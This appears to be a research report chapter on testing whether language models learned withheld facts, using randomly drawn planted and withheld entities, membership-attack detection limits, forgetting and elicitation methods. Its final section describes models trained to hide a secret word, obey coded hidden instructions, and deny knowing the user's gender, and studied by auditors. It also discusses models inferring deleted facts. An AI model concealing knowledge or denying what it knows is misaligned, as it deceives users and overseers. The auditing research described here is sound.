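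In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) looked for correct answers that had no apparent source in the training data. They studied mBERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 103 languages. For each fact it completed correctly in a given language, they searched the Wikipedia text for a passage that mentioned both the subject and the answer. Many of the facts without such a passage were easy to guess. Some questions contained the answer, such as who owns Sega Sports R&D. In others, a person's name suggested the answer, as with the native language of Go Hyeon-jeong (Korean).

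The remaining facts were hard to guess, such as which network first aired *Crime & Punishment*. Zhao and colleagues think mBERT probably learned these facts from text in another language. Their search required exact matches, so it could also have missed passages that worded the names differently.

Language models also tend to follow familiar plots when they write the fiction. Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiment with invented stories, and one question was what message Sarah had found hidden in an antique locket. The options were map coordinates, an old photograph, a secret code and a heartfelt apology note. The correct answer was the secret code, which a reader familiar with mystery stories might well choose. The models tested answered 54 percent of these questions correctly, or 58 percent when the model writing the fiction had composed the whole story first.

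### Inferring a fact from scattered evidence

These clues all appear in the question itself, but in the experiment with City 50337 the evidence was spread over thousands of training statements, and the question contained only a meaningless number. *Connecting the Dots* describes training ten copies of GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities. When asked directly which city a number stood for, the models named the right one 56 percent of the time on average. The researchers wanted to know whether a developer can keep a model from learning something dangerous by deleting every statement of it from the training data. Their result suggests that this may fail if enough indirect evidence remains.

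In one of four other tasks, the models saw only the results of coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90 percent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time. The models were not very accurate when asked for the bias, but copies trained on the more biased coin assigned more probability to the higher figure. This difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 correctly.

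When the researchers instead gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training statements in a prompt, it essentially failed on the cities and the coins. This suggests that the models had made the inference during training rather than while answering.

The ability was unreliable, especially for complicated patterns, and the researchers doubted that models of the time could make inferences complex enough to be dangerous. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both models, and both are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can infer.

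In later experiments, models also drew conclusions that were not in their training data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes one in which researchers trained models to make choices that fitted a pattern, such as always taking the risky option. Some of the models could then describe themselves as risk-taking. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises another, in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave in general as if it were from the 19th century.

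*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) tested a much simpler inference, from two invented facts to a third. The researchers taught a model who was whose mother and where the children had studied, but never mentioned a mother and her child's university together. The model was right 14 percent of the time when asked where a given mother's child had studied, and 36 percent of the time if it had first been trained on the family ties for 20 rounds. The improvement may not be robust, since 15 rounds did not help at all, and with 100 options to choose from, the score rose only from 8 to 16 percent. With both facts in the prompt, the model was right 95 percent of the time.

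A model could infer a withheld composer's birthplace in the same way. If a planted biography says that its subject grew up in Graz and went to school with Odrin Kessavel, a model might conclude that Kessavel came from Graz too. The team therefore can't mention its withheld composers in the planted biographies, even in passing.

### Setting the guessing rate with a random draw

A model can infer a fact only if something it has read depends on that fact. The distances in the City 50337 experiment depended on where Paris is. No text depends on a birthplace that the team drew at random and kept sealed, so the model has nothing to infer it from. The draw also limits guessing. However much a model knows about composers and names, the best it can do is give the most probable town for each composer, so

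highest guessing rate = average over composers of the largest P(town | what the model can learn from other sources)

With a uniform draw from 100 towns, independent of the name, this is the familiar 1 percent.

Suppose instead that the team wants believable composers and gives Hungarian names to those born in Hungary, Portuguese names to those born in Portugal, and so on. The list covers ten countries with ten towns each. A model that recognises the country from the name has ten towns to choose from, so it guesses the birthplace correctly 10 percent of the time.

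A model that guesses correctly 10 percent of the time has about a 98 percent chance of giving five or more right answers about 100 withheld composers. That result is very unlikely at a guessing rate of 1 percent, so a team that still thought the rate was 1 percent would almost certainly mistake the correct guesses for a leak.

The team can keep the believable names and use 10 percent as its guessing rate. Or it can draw the town independently of the name, so that a composer with a Hungarian name is as likely to come from Porto as from Szeged. A model that guesses from the name will then still answer with Hungarian towns, but it will be right 1 time in 100. Some biographies will look odd, but 1 percent will be the correct guessing rate.

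Each possible value also has to be equally likely to be drawn. If 20 percent of the composers were born in Vienna, a model could learn this from the planted biographies and score about 20 percent on the withheld composers by always answering "Vienna".

Multiple-choice questions need the same treatment. If the team draws the three wrong towns at random from the same list as the right one, the options contain no clue and the guessing rate is exactly 25 percent. But the models that wrote the Glianorex questions had access to the right answer when they generated the wrong ones, so those options may contain clues.

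### Measuring the guessing rate when there was no draw

A birthplace can be drawn at random, but the facts about an imaginary organ have to fit together, so the team has to measure how well a model can guess them. It can do this by asking the model about withheld entities from the same generator. The score on these includes whatever the model can guess from names, answer options and the writer's habits, so the gap between the planted and withheld scores estimates what the planted text taught the model about those entities. Comparing the planted score with the model's score before training would be less reliable, because training can also raise accuracy on unseen entities, as it did with FictionalQA.

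The team can't use the withheld entities both to measure the guessing rate and to certify that the model doesn't know them, because a score of 30 percent could mean either good guessing or a leak. If the facts about the entities had been drawn at random, the team could calculate the guessing rate and compare the score with it. Otherwise, the team needs a reference model that can't have seen the material, such as one whose training ended before the material was invented. If that model also scores 30 percent, guessing is the likely explanation.

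The reference model has to be about as good at guessing as the model under test. In Zhou and colleagues' work, older models scored close to chance on questions that newer ones often got right. If one of those older models were the reference, a newer model could look contaminated when it was only guessing better.

A reference model may also decline to answer. *Connecting the Dots* found that untrained models often did so, which would have made the guessing rate look too low. The paper usually estimated that rate from the trained model's answers to other questions instead. In a task with 19 hidden arithmetic functions, for example, the baseline for each function was how often the model gave that function's correct definition when asked about the others. A model that always answered with one of the 19 definitions would match 1 time in 19 on average.

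Shuffling the answers this way corrects for a model's tendency to favour certain answers, but not for clues in names. If the team shuffled the towns among all its composers with national names, the model's answers would match about 1 percent of the time, even though it had guessed the right town 10 percent of the time. Shuffling only among composers from the same country would give the right figure, but the team would first have to realise that the names revealed the country.

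These repairs are not available for most real facts, except those like winning lottery numbers, which are drawn at random. For example, nobody can redraw Jean Marais's native language independently of his name, and he has no withheld counterpart made by the same process. Training a reference model without any text that mentions him would be impractical.

The nearest substitute is to delete questions that are easy to guess. Poerner and colleagues first removed those whose answer appeared in the name, such as which company makes the Apple Watch. For questions about people, they then asked BERT which language, city or country each part of the name was common in, and dropped the question if the right answer was among its top three. This second filter removed 58 percent of the questions about native languages. Together, the two filters lowered the smaller BERT model's average score on the whole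 test from 29.2 to 20.2 percent.

The filter for people's names catches only associations that BERT itself outputs, so a model that has learned more about names would need a stricter filter. There is also no way to calculate what a model would score if it had learned nothing about the remaining people and things, so some of the 20.2 percent may still come from guessing.

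## How many copies a test needs before it can detect an entity

The certificate's fourth premise is that the test would catch a model that knows the answer. Drawing birthplaces at random fixes how often a model will guess right, but it can't establish this premise, so the team has to count how many planted composers the test detects. That count depends heavily on how often each biography appeared in the training data. The certificate therefore needs a limit of detection, the smallest number of copies at which the test reliably detects a composer. A chemist who finds no lead in a water sample reports the same kind of limit, the smallest amount of lead the method reliably picks up.

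Some of the best measurements come from Hubble, a project in which Wei and colleagues randomly assigned texts to be inserted into training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though smaller datasets of inserted texts used only some of these counts. The eight core models have one or eight billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each combination has a standard version, trained without the insertions, and a perturbed version, trained on the same text in nearly the same order with the insertions spliced between documents. To make the counts accurate, the researchers first removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions. The inserted copies made up 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one.

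The Hubble biographies are the project's closest match to the invented composers. A program filled a template with a fictional person's nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and a long random identifier. It chose names and birthplaces to suit the nationality, so a model can partly guess these details from one another, but it has no such clues to the identifier. Even the standard models, which were not trained on the biographies, had some success at naming a person's nationality from the name.

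### Detection from one copy to 256

Wei and colleagues ran four membership attacks (loss, zlib, Min-K% and Min-K%++) on the models trained on 500 billion tokens, using the texts with zero copies as non-members. The table gives the best AUC among the four attacks for biographies. The "share detected" columns are rough estimates. They assume that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and they use a threshold that flags 1 percent of withheld biographies.

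| Copies | Best AUC, 8 billion parameters | Share detected | Best AUC, 1 billion parameters | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 2% | 0.509 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.686 | 5% | 0.565 | 2% |
| 16 | 0.897 | 30% | 0.715 | 6% |
| 64 | 1.0 | 99% or more | 0.947 | 48% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 99% or more | 1.0 | 99% or more |

For the larger model, detection goes from nearly useless to nearly perfect between 4 and 64 copies. At a strict threshold, the test with an AUC of 0.897 still missed about 70 of every 100 biographies. The best attack also changed with the number of copies. Min-K%++ did best at one and four copies, while plain loss separated the two groups perfectly at 64. At 256 copies, the AUC for Min-K%++ fell to 0.983.

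The standard models provide a check on these figures because they never trained on any of the inserted texts, so an attack that seems to work on them is only picking up chance differences between the groups. For biographies, the attacks scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on the standard eight-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the 0.571 at one copy is a real effect. The evidence is weaker for passages from little-read books, where loss had an AUC of 0.539 at one copy but also scored 0.522 on the standard model. Chance differences could therefore explain about half of the apparent signal.

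The withheld texts must also be unrelated to the planted ones. Wei and colleagues inserted some items from a test of elliptical sentences and withheld others. The standard models scored close to zero on the test, but the perturbed models got more than half of the withheld items right because many of those items shared their first sentence with an inserted one. An evaluator who used such items to set a threshold would set it too high and miss entities the model had learned.

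### What a negative result is worth

Suppose the team has a test that flags 1 percent of withheld composers and 95 of 100 composers planted at 64 copies. It wants to know whether a model trained on the biography of some other composer, the target, equally often. Before running the test, it puts the chance of that at 10 percent. If the test finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

chance after a negative result = (prior × miss rate) / (prior × miss rate + (1 − prior) × (1 − false positive rate))

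which here is

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.6 percent

Now suppose the concern is that the training data contained a single copy of a composer's biography, and the test detects only 3 percent of single-copy composers. The same negative result then lowers the chance that the copy was there from 10 percent to only 9.8 percent. Running the test again would hardly help, because a biography the model learned too weakly for the test to detect once will probably be missed again.

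The miss rate is an estimate. With five misses among 100 planted composers, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is about 10 percent. Using that bound in the formula raises the chance after a negative result from 0.6 to 1.1 percent. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent, a team has to plant 299 composers and detect every one. An error in the false positive rate matters much less. If the test really flags 5 percent of withheld composers, the chance after a negative result is still about 0.6 percent.

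Usually nobody knows how many copies the model might have trained on. Suppose the 10 percent chance of exposure consists of a 9 percent chance that the model trained on one copy and a 1 percent chance that it trained on 64. After a negative result, the chance of 64 copies falls to about 0.05 percent, while the chance of one copy is still 8.9 percent. A certificate that gave only the combined figure would show a drop from 10 percent to 9 and make the test look like a failure, although it has nearly ruled out heavy exposure. A certificate is more useful if it reports the result separately for each number of copies.

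### Corpus size, model size and forgetting

The 64 copies in the table apply to one model and one corpus. When Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts the same number of times into 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly all their tests, an effect they call dilution. Larger models memorised texts after fewer copies. Models with more layers also memorised slightly more when the number of parameters was held roughly constant.

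These effects make it hard to apply one model's detection limit to another. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the larger Hubble corpus, and today's leading models have far more parameters than Hubble's eight billion. More training data would raise the number of copies needed and a larger model would lower it, but the Hubble runs are too small to show which effect is stronger at that scale. Finding the limit for a particular model requires planting entities in its training data, which normally only the developer can do.

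A few developers have made it possible for outside researchers to measure what a test catches and misses in large models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two open Swiss models, with eight and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The developers prepared synthetic pretraining data for research on memorisation and data poisoning, and published a dataset of poisoned text and canaries. They also made the training data, the training code and intermediate versions of the models public.

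The timing of the copies matters as well as their number. Hubble tested this with one-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. When texts were inserted only in the first quarter of training, scores at intermediate checkpoints rose until the insertions stopped, then declined as the models forgot the texts. Texts inserted only in the last quarter had a stronger effect than the same number of copies spread over the whole run.

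Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked this rise and decline in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and resumed training open models called OLMo from saved checkpoints. They inserted 40 of the passages once and another 40 ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart. The last 40 also appeared ten times, but in a different wording each time. After each training step, the researchers measured the probability the models gave to the final words of test sentences. Some came straight from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some could be completed only by combining several facts.

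Each insertion produced an immediate gain in log-probability, which then faded. To track the fading, Chang and colleagues calculated

share of gain kept = (log-probability now − log-probability before the first copy) / (log-probability at the last peak − log-probability before the first copy)

The share of the gain that remained fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak. For a seven-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens, each tenfold increase in steps erased about a quarter of the gain from identical copies. If that line continued to zero, the model would lose the whole gain after about 100 billion further tokens. Across all conditions for models of that size, the estimates range from about 70 billion tokens to a little over a trillion. These are long extrapolations, because training covered only about six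 billion tokens after the last copy. The estimates also depend on how the developer trains. With a sixteenth of the usual batch size, which made the model update its parameters more often per token, the estimate of 100 billion fell to about three billion.

Chang and colleagues infer that there is a "learnability threshold", an interval between appearances of a fact beyond which a model never learns it, however long training lasts. At shorter intervals, the fact comes up again before the model has lost the previous gain, so the gains add up until the model can state the fact. This is a hypothesis, since they measured probabilities and did not check what the models would answer. Their estimates of the threshold for the one-billion-parameter model, excluding its unstable earliest checkpoint, range from about 13 to 135 billion tokens. The Hubble result fits this range, as the models that forgot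 their early insertions had trained on 75 billion tokens after seeing them.

Another experiment seems to point the other way. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Sun, Miller and colleagues wrote five paragraphs of claims that contradict common knowledge, each in 200 wordings, and inserted them while further training Google's PaLM model. One paragraph stated that mammals came to earth 79 million years ago. After as few as ten presentations, the model still predicted some of the key words 10,000 training steps later.

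The two results are compatible because the training steps differ greatly in size. Most of Sun and colleagues' experiments used batches of two examples, and an inserted paragraph replaced one of them. Ten thousand such steps cover 20,000 examples, whereas the Hubble models processed nearly 37 million sequences after the first quarter of training. A fact planted during a short final round of training can therefore be much easier to detect than the same fact planted during pretraining, so a detection limit from one does not apply to the other.

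If a model has forgotten everything it learned from a biography, a negative test result correctly indicates that no trace remains, even though the biography was in the training data. But failing to detect a trace is poor evidence that the model has lost it. Using a reference model, Banaei and colleagues detected traces of single insertions that their other attacks barely picked up.

### The limit depends on the question

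A detection limit depends on the test as much as on the model. Asking the Hubble models which username fitted a personality showed that they had learned about the users from the chat logs, but asking which personality fitted a username did not. The best score on the username question was 34 percent, against 10 percent for guessing, and came at 64 copies from the eight-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus. On the personality question, the models gave the correct answer a lower probability as they memorised the chats better. An evaluator who had asked only that question would have concluded that 64 copies had taught the model nothing about the users.

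After training on many copies of a biography, the models could pick the person's random identifier from a list, and could write it out when given the rest of the biography. Given only the name, they wrote a generic sentence. But they could give the email addresses in response to every kind of question. The result for one attribute is a poor guide to another from the same page, so the team should not assume a test that finds birthplaces would also find a composer's teacher.

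Using a different format in testing than in training can even reverse the result. Wei and colleagues inserted some puzzles from a test called WinoGrande into the training data as multiple-choice questions, then tested the models on the same puzzles written as sentences with the blank filled in. Accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. An evaluator who treated unusually high scores as a sign of contamination would have judged the most contaminated items to be the cleanest.

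A model can also learn the facts in a text before it can recite the text, so a recitation test can miss much of what the model has learned. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o expand each invented event into a structured list of facts, and then into documents in five styles, including news stories, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. They further trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5 percent fiction and 95 percent ordinary web text. With enough repetition, the models could complete the last 50 tokens of the training documents exactly, which they almost never managed for documents held out of training. But their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose within the first 500 steps, in fewer than five passes over the documents and well before even the strongest models could recite them all.

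When the model was trained on the fact lists, its loss on them fell almost to zero, a sign that it had memorised most of them, yet its accuracy on the questions improved less than with any of the other training sets. The comparison is imperfect because the lists made up a much smaller dataset than the documents, so training repeated them more often. Still, the result agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model that can reproduce a single biography of each person may still fail to answer questions about them.

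Developers can also widen this gap on purpose. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus with a variant of the Goldfish objective, which leaves some of the tokens in each passage out of the loss so that the model does not learn to reproduce the passage word for word. They report that this strongly suppressed verbatim recall even after 128 exposures without hurting performance on ordinary tasks. A recitation test can therefore fail to detect 128 copies of a text in such a model, even though the model may well have learned what the text was about. A detection limit measured on models trained with the usual objective, such as Hubble's, would be far too low here.

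A team can miss fewer planted composers by asking about each one in several directions and formats, and counting it as detected if the model answers any of the questions correctly. The team then has to apply the same rule to the withheld composers, because every additional question adds a chance of a false alarm.

### Whether the target is as memorable as the planted entities

The calculation with the 95 detected composers assumed that a model would remember the target about as well as it remembered them. For a withheld composer from the same generator, this is reasonable because the content is similar. It is less safe given how the composer might leak, since the leak might be a single forum post in somebody else's words. For a real person or event, the assumption needs support on every point.

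Planted facts may be unusually memorable because they are odd. Sun and colleagues compared their five paragraphs, which contradicted common knowledge, with mundane versions that used the same key words in sensible contexts and with versions whose words they had shuffled at random. The model forgot the mundane and shuffled versions much faster. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a team could find every bizarre fact it planted and still miss an ordinary one. A plausible entity, such as a composer born in a plausible town, is therefore a better stand-in for most real people than a bizarre one, such as a government of Mars.

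Surprising facts also spread to answers where they don't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After learning from one text that joy is associated with the colour vermilion, a model stated that polluted water can be vermilion too. The probability the model gave the key word before training predicted the amount of spill-over. The word tended to turn up in unrelated answers if that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and rarely did if it was higher. Three presentations of a text, 20 training steps apart, were enough for the pattern to appear.

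Most of the composers' birthplaces probably fall below that line, since a model assigns little probability to any particular small town. After training, the model may therefore start to name the planted towns when asked about other people, including the withheld composers. The random draw keeps this spill-over from raising the guessing rate, but a test that only looked for mentions of planted towns would produce false alarms. Adding intermediate explanations before the surprising word can reduce the spill-over. In PaLM 2, rewriting the texts that caused the most spill-over this way reduced it by a median of 75 percent, and the model still learned the original text.

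A real composer has pupils, a publisher and perhaps a plaque in his birthplace, and pages about any of these can reinforce what a model learned from his biography. A planted composer usually has only the biography, so a test might be more sensitive to real facts than the planted ones suggest. Wei and colleagues looked for such an effect by inserting passages from popular and unpopular books into training data, expecting the models to memorise the popular ones better because people discuss them more online. They found no noticeable difference at one billion parameters and only a slight one at eight billion. However, they tested memory of passages, and links to other pages may matter more for memory of facts.

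Most Hubble insertions are also exact duplicates, whereas people who write about a real event each use their own words. Wei and colleagues trained two more models on biographies that GPT-4.1 mini had reworded for every copy. When the question supplied the whole biography except for one fact, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies picked the missing fact every time at high numbers of copies, while the model trained on reworded copies did so 89 percent of the time. When the question supplied only the name, the model trained on reworded copies did better. But models trained on reworded questions from the exam benchmark MMLU did no better than chance on the originals.

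Chang and colleagues found that identical copies raised probabilities more at first than reworded copies did, but the gain faded faster, and after about 2,000 steps the two were at a similar level. A team that plants exact duplicates and tests soon afterwards will therefore tend to overestimate how well it could detect a fact that appeared in varied wording much earlier in training.

The number and mix of planted entities can also matter. *How do language models learn facts?* describes small models trained only on synthetic biographies. They quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was, then stalled at exactly the loss of an ideal model that uses only those frequencies. During this plateau, the models were forming the internal mechanism for looking up a fact by name, and they began to learn who was born where only after it ended. The plateau's length was almost proportional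 to the number of people in the data, and it was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others.

A large model that has already learned millions of real facts presumably has such machinery, so the plateau may matter less for it. In a small model trained from scratch, a composer with four copies might be easier to detect when others appear 256 times than when everyone appears four times. Wei and colleagues checked for a related problem by training three models, each with only one category of insertion, and found that these behaved like the model with all of them. Interference between biographies and, say, book passages is therefore unlikely, but biographies could still affect one another.

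In the same experiments, the models became overconfident about people they had never read about as soon as they began to learn facts about individuals. A test that treated a confident answer as a sign of knowledge would therefore start flagging withheld people as known at about the point when it could first detect planted ones.

A team with access to the training process can deal with much of this by planting some composers early and others late, in one wording or many, as full biographies or passing mentions, and at every number of copies from one upwards. It should then use the sensitivity from the planted group that most resembles the feared leak, or the lowest sensitivity if it can't tell which group that is. For a single forum post from early in training, the matching group is the composers mentioned once, in passing and early on. In Hubble, even full biographies inserted once at random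 points in training were barely detectable.

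## Knowledge that a model has but does not show

A model can train on dozens of copies of a composer's biography and still fail a question about it. The evaluator may have asked the question in the wrong direction, sampled too few answers, or not let the model reason first. The developer may have trained the model to decline when it is unsure, or to conceal the fact. All of these look like ignorance to someone who sees only the model's answers. The fourth premise therefore depends on elicitation (getting a model to state what it knows) as well as on the number of copies in the training data.

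### The direction of the question

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to try to separate facts that a model hasn't stored from facts that it has stored but can't recall. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the answer, then had it either continue the text or answer a question about what came next. A fact counted as stored if the model was usually right in either format. For a fact to count as known, the model had to pass four questions without seeing the passage, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. For a passage about Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question would be "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" and a reverse question would be "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

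Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts by this measure. When they answered without reasoning, they still failed to recall 26 to 34 percent. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its stored facts when asked directly and 74 percent when asked in reverse. On multiple-choice questions the reverse direction was no harder, so the models could often recognise an answer they couldn't produce. Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

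Rare facts were also harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most-visited fifth, but it recalled only 63.3 percent of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6 percent of the stored popular ones. A composer who appears in only one biography is at the rare end, so a team should expect plain questions to miss some of what its model has learned.

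The storage test probably counts some good guesses as stored facts, because a hundred words about a band narrow down what comes next. Calderon and colleagues had a language model pick facts that seemed hard to guess, but they had no invented facts to check whether those picks really were hard to guess. A team that had invented composers and withheld them from the training data could run the same completion test on the composers' biographies, cut off just before the birthplace. A success rate above 1 percent would mean that the model could infer the town from the passage or that the file had leaked into the training data.

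### Answers that never come up

A single answer is a poor sample of what a model might say, so an evaluator can ask the same question many times. Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2025 that even a thousand answers may not be enough. They define knowledge by how a model ranks possible answers, whichever one it happens to give. For one question,

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

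A question can have more than one right answer because the same answer can be worded in several ways. The score may be external, such as the probability of the answer, or the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For an internal score, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden state (the numbers it computes in its intermediate layers) after it has processed a question and an answer. They trained the probe on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

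The researchers tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company made a certain vehicle. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe gave the highest K for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40 percent higher than that of the best external score, with a gap of 57 percent for Gemma 2 and 14 percent for Llama 3.

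One question was about who makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" about 1 percent. The researchers show two right and four wrong candidate answers, which make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking by probability put the right answer first in three of these pairs, and the probe did so in all eight. Gemma 2 never produced the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in the 1,000 samples. In 9 percent of all the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it.

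Some of this gap could come from the probe. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with ordinary answers in two older models. The probes were more accurate, but often because their confidence better matched their accuracy. On two of three datasets, the probe was rarely confident of the right answer when the model was confident of a wrong one. That explanation is less likely for the 2025 results, because the probe there ranked rival answers to the same question. But that probe had been trained on about 2,000 questions of the same four types, and may have learned which answers tend to be right. For example, a probe that had learned that vehicles often carry their maker's name would also rank Volvo above BMW.

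Drawing the birthplaces at random removes this doubt. If a model has no information about a composer, the correct town is equally likely to appear anywhere in the ranking of 100, so K is 0.5 on average whatever the probe has learned about towns. Over 100 withheld composers, an average above about 0.55 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. The team can use the planted composers to measure how much the probe adds to plain questioning, provided they train the probe on some of these composers and test it on others.

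Taking more answers also gives a model more chances to guess correctly. If it picks one of 100 towns at random each time, it has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, chance of naming the right one at least once in 100 tries. One right answer in 100 means little unless the model gets one much more often for planted composers than for withheld ones.

### Room to reason

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps them work through the steps of a mathematics problem. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that it also helps models recall facts that require no such steps, such as where someone was born. They tested three models on two sets of questions, with reasoning switched on and off, and measured the share of questions for which at least one of up to 100 answers was right. Reasoning raised that share for every model on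 both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

Part of the benefit came from the extra computation. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent with this filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain came from more than switching the model into its reasoning mode. On the harder set, accuracy fell again when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

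The content of the reasoning mattered too. The model got the tenth king of Nepal wrong when it answered without reasoning, but named him correctly after listing the earlier kings. To test this more generally, the researchers extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length.

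Recalled facts can also be false. On the harder questions, 41.4 percent of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4 percent when at least one was wrong. Hard questions probably produce more errors in both the recalled facts and the answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

Calderon and colleagues provide some evidence that reasoning helps models retrieve facts, not just guess better. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't state directly, against 5 to 20 percent of the facts they hadn't stored. The leading models still failed to recall 11 to 12 percent of all the facts. Models can also recall more than their usual reasoning retrieves. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling one reasoning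 model to think step by step raised its recall by just over 1 percent, and that reinforcement learning can train models to reason in ways that improve recall.

An evaluator should therefore allow reasoning, but tests on planted composers may understate how much reasoning helps with real people. To recall where Brahms was born, a model can use what it knows about his teachers, his friends and the orchestras he worked with. For a planted composer, it has only the other facts in the biography.

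### Refusals and familiar names

Developers train chat models to decline some questions instead of making up answers. Such a refusal is imperfect evidence of ignorance, because it depends on a signal inside the model that can be wrong.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for that signal in two Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a hidden state down into a small number of components from a very large set, many of which correspond to something people can recognise. For each component they calculated

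separation = (share of unknown entities that activate it) − (share of known entities that activate it)

They scored each component by how well it separated the groups on its worst of the four entity types, then chose the component with the highest score. It responded to Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, and to a film called "20 Angry Men". They found a matching component for known entities by reversing the subtraction.

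To check that these components affected behaviour, the researchers changed them directly. When they strengthened the "unknown" component in the smaller model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also a question about a famous player. It refused much less often when they removed the component's direction from its parameters. Strengthening the "known" component made the model invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

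The refusal about the famous player matters most for a certificate, because nothing had removed the facts about the player from the model. A model's weak trace of a composer could likewise fail to suppress the "unknown" signal, and the model would then decline a question it could have answered.

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the labels behind these signals have errors, because a model can guess two facts about someone it has never read about, or fail to recall the particular facts it was asked for. They also looked for a component that would predict whether an answer would be wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, the best component they found in a small Gemma model told the right answer from the wrong one about 73 percent of the time.

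A later study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), separates familiarity from the habit of abstaining. It used 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and 240 invented ones. Probes could tell the real entities from the invented ones in all four model families, yet only one of the 12 models, Gemma 4 12B, refused to answer any questions. Qwen3 14B confidently made up answers about obscure Polish entities, although its hidden states distinguished real names from invented ones. In Gemma, adjusting a familiarity signal raised refusals about well-known entities from 24 to 100 percent and lowered refusals about unknown ones from 73 percent to zero.

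A probe that separates real names from invented ones might only be detecting how invented names look. Brzezinka matched the names for length in tokens, which rules out one such clue. Comparing planted composers with withheld ones rules out all of them, because a random draw decides which composers are planted. If a probe can reliably tell new planted composers from withheld ones, the difference must come from training. That result would still show only that the model recognises the name, which it could have learned from a leaked list without birthplaces.

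Asking a model whether it recognises someone is even less reliable. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14 to 20 percent of made-up names. If a model says it has heard of a withheld composer, the most likely explanation may be that it often makes such claims. When a model refuses to answer, a better approach is to have it choose the most likely of the 100 towns even if it is unsure, and to compare its accuracy on the planted and withheld groups.

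### Models trained to keep a secret

Concealment is hard to study because researchers rarely know what a model is concealing. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to keep secrets that the researchers already knew. One family of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another followed instructions hidden in a simple code without revealing them. A third gave advice suited to the user's gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. The researchers first confirmed that each model could use its secret about as well as an ordinary model given the same information in its prompt. They then measured how often a smaller auditor model could work out the secret using various methods.

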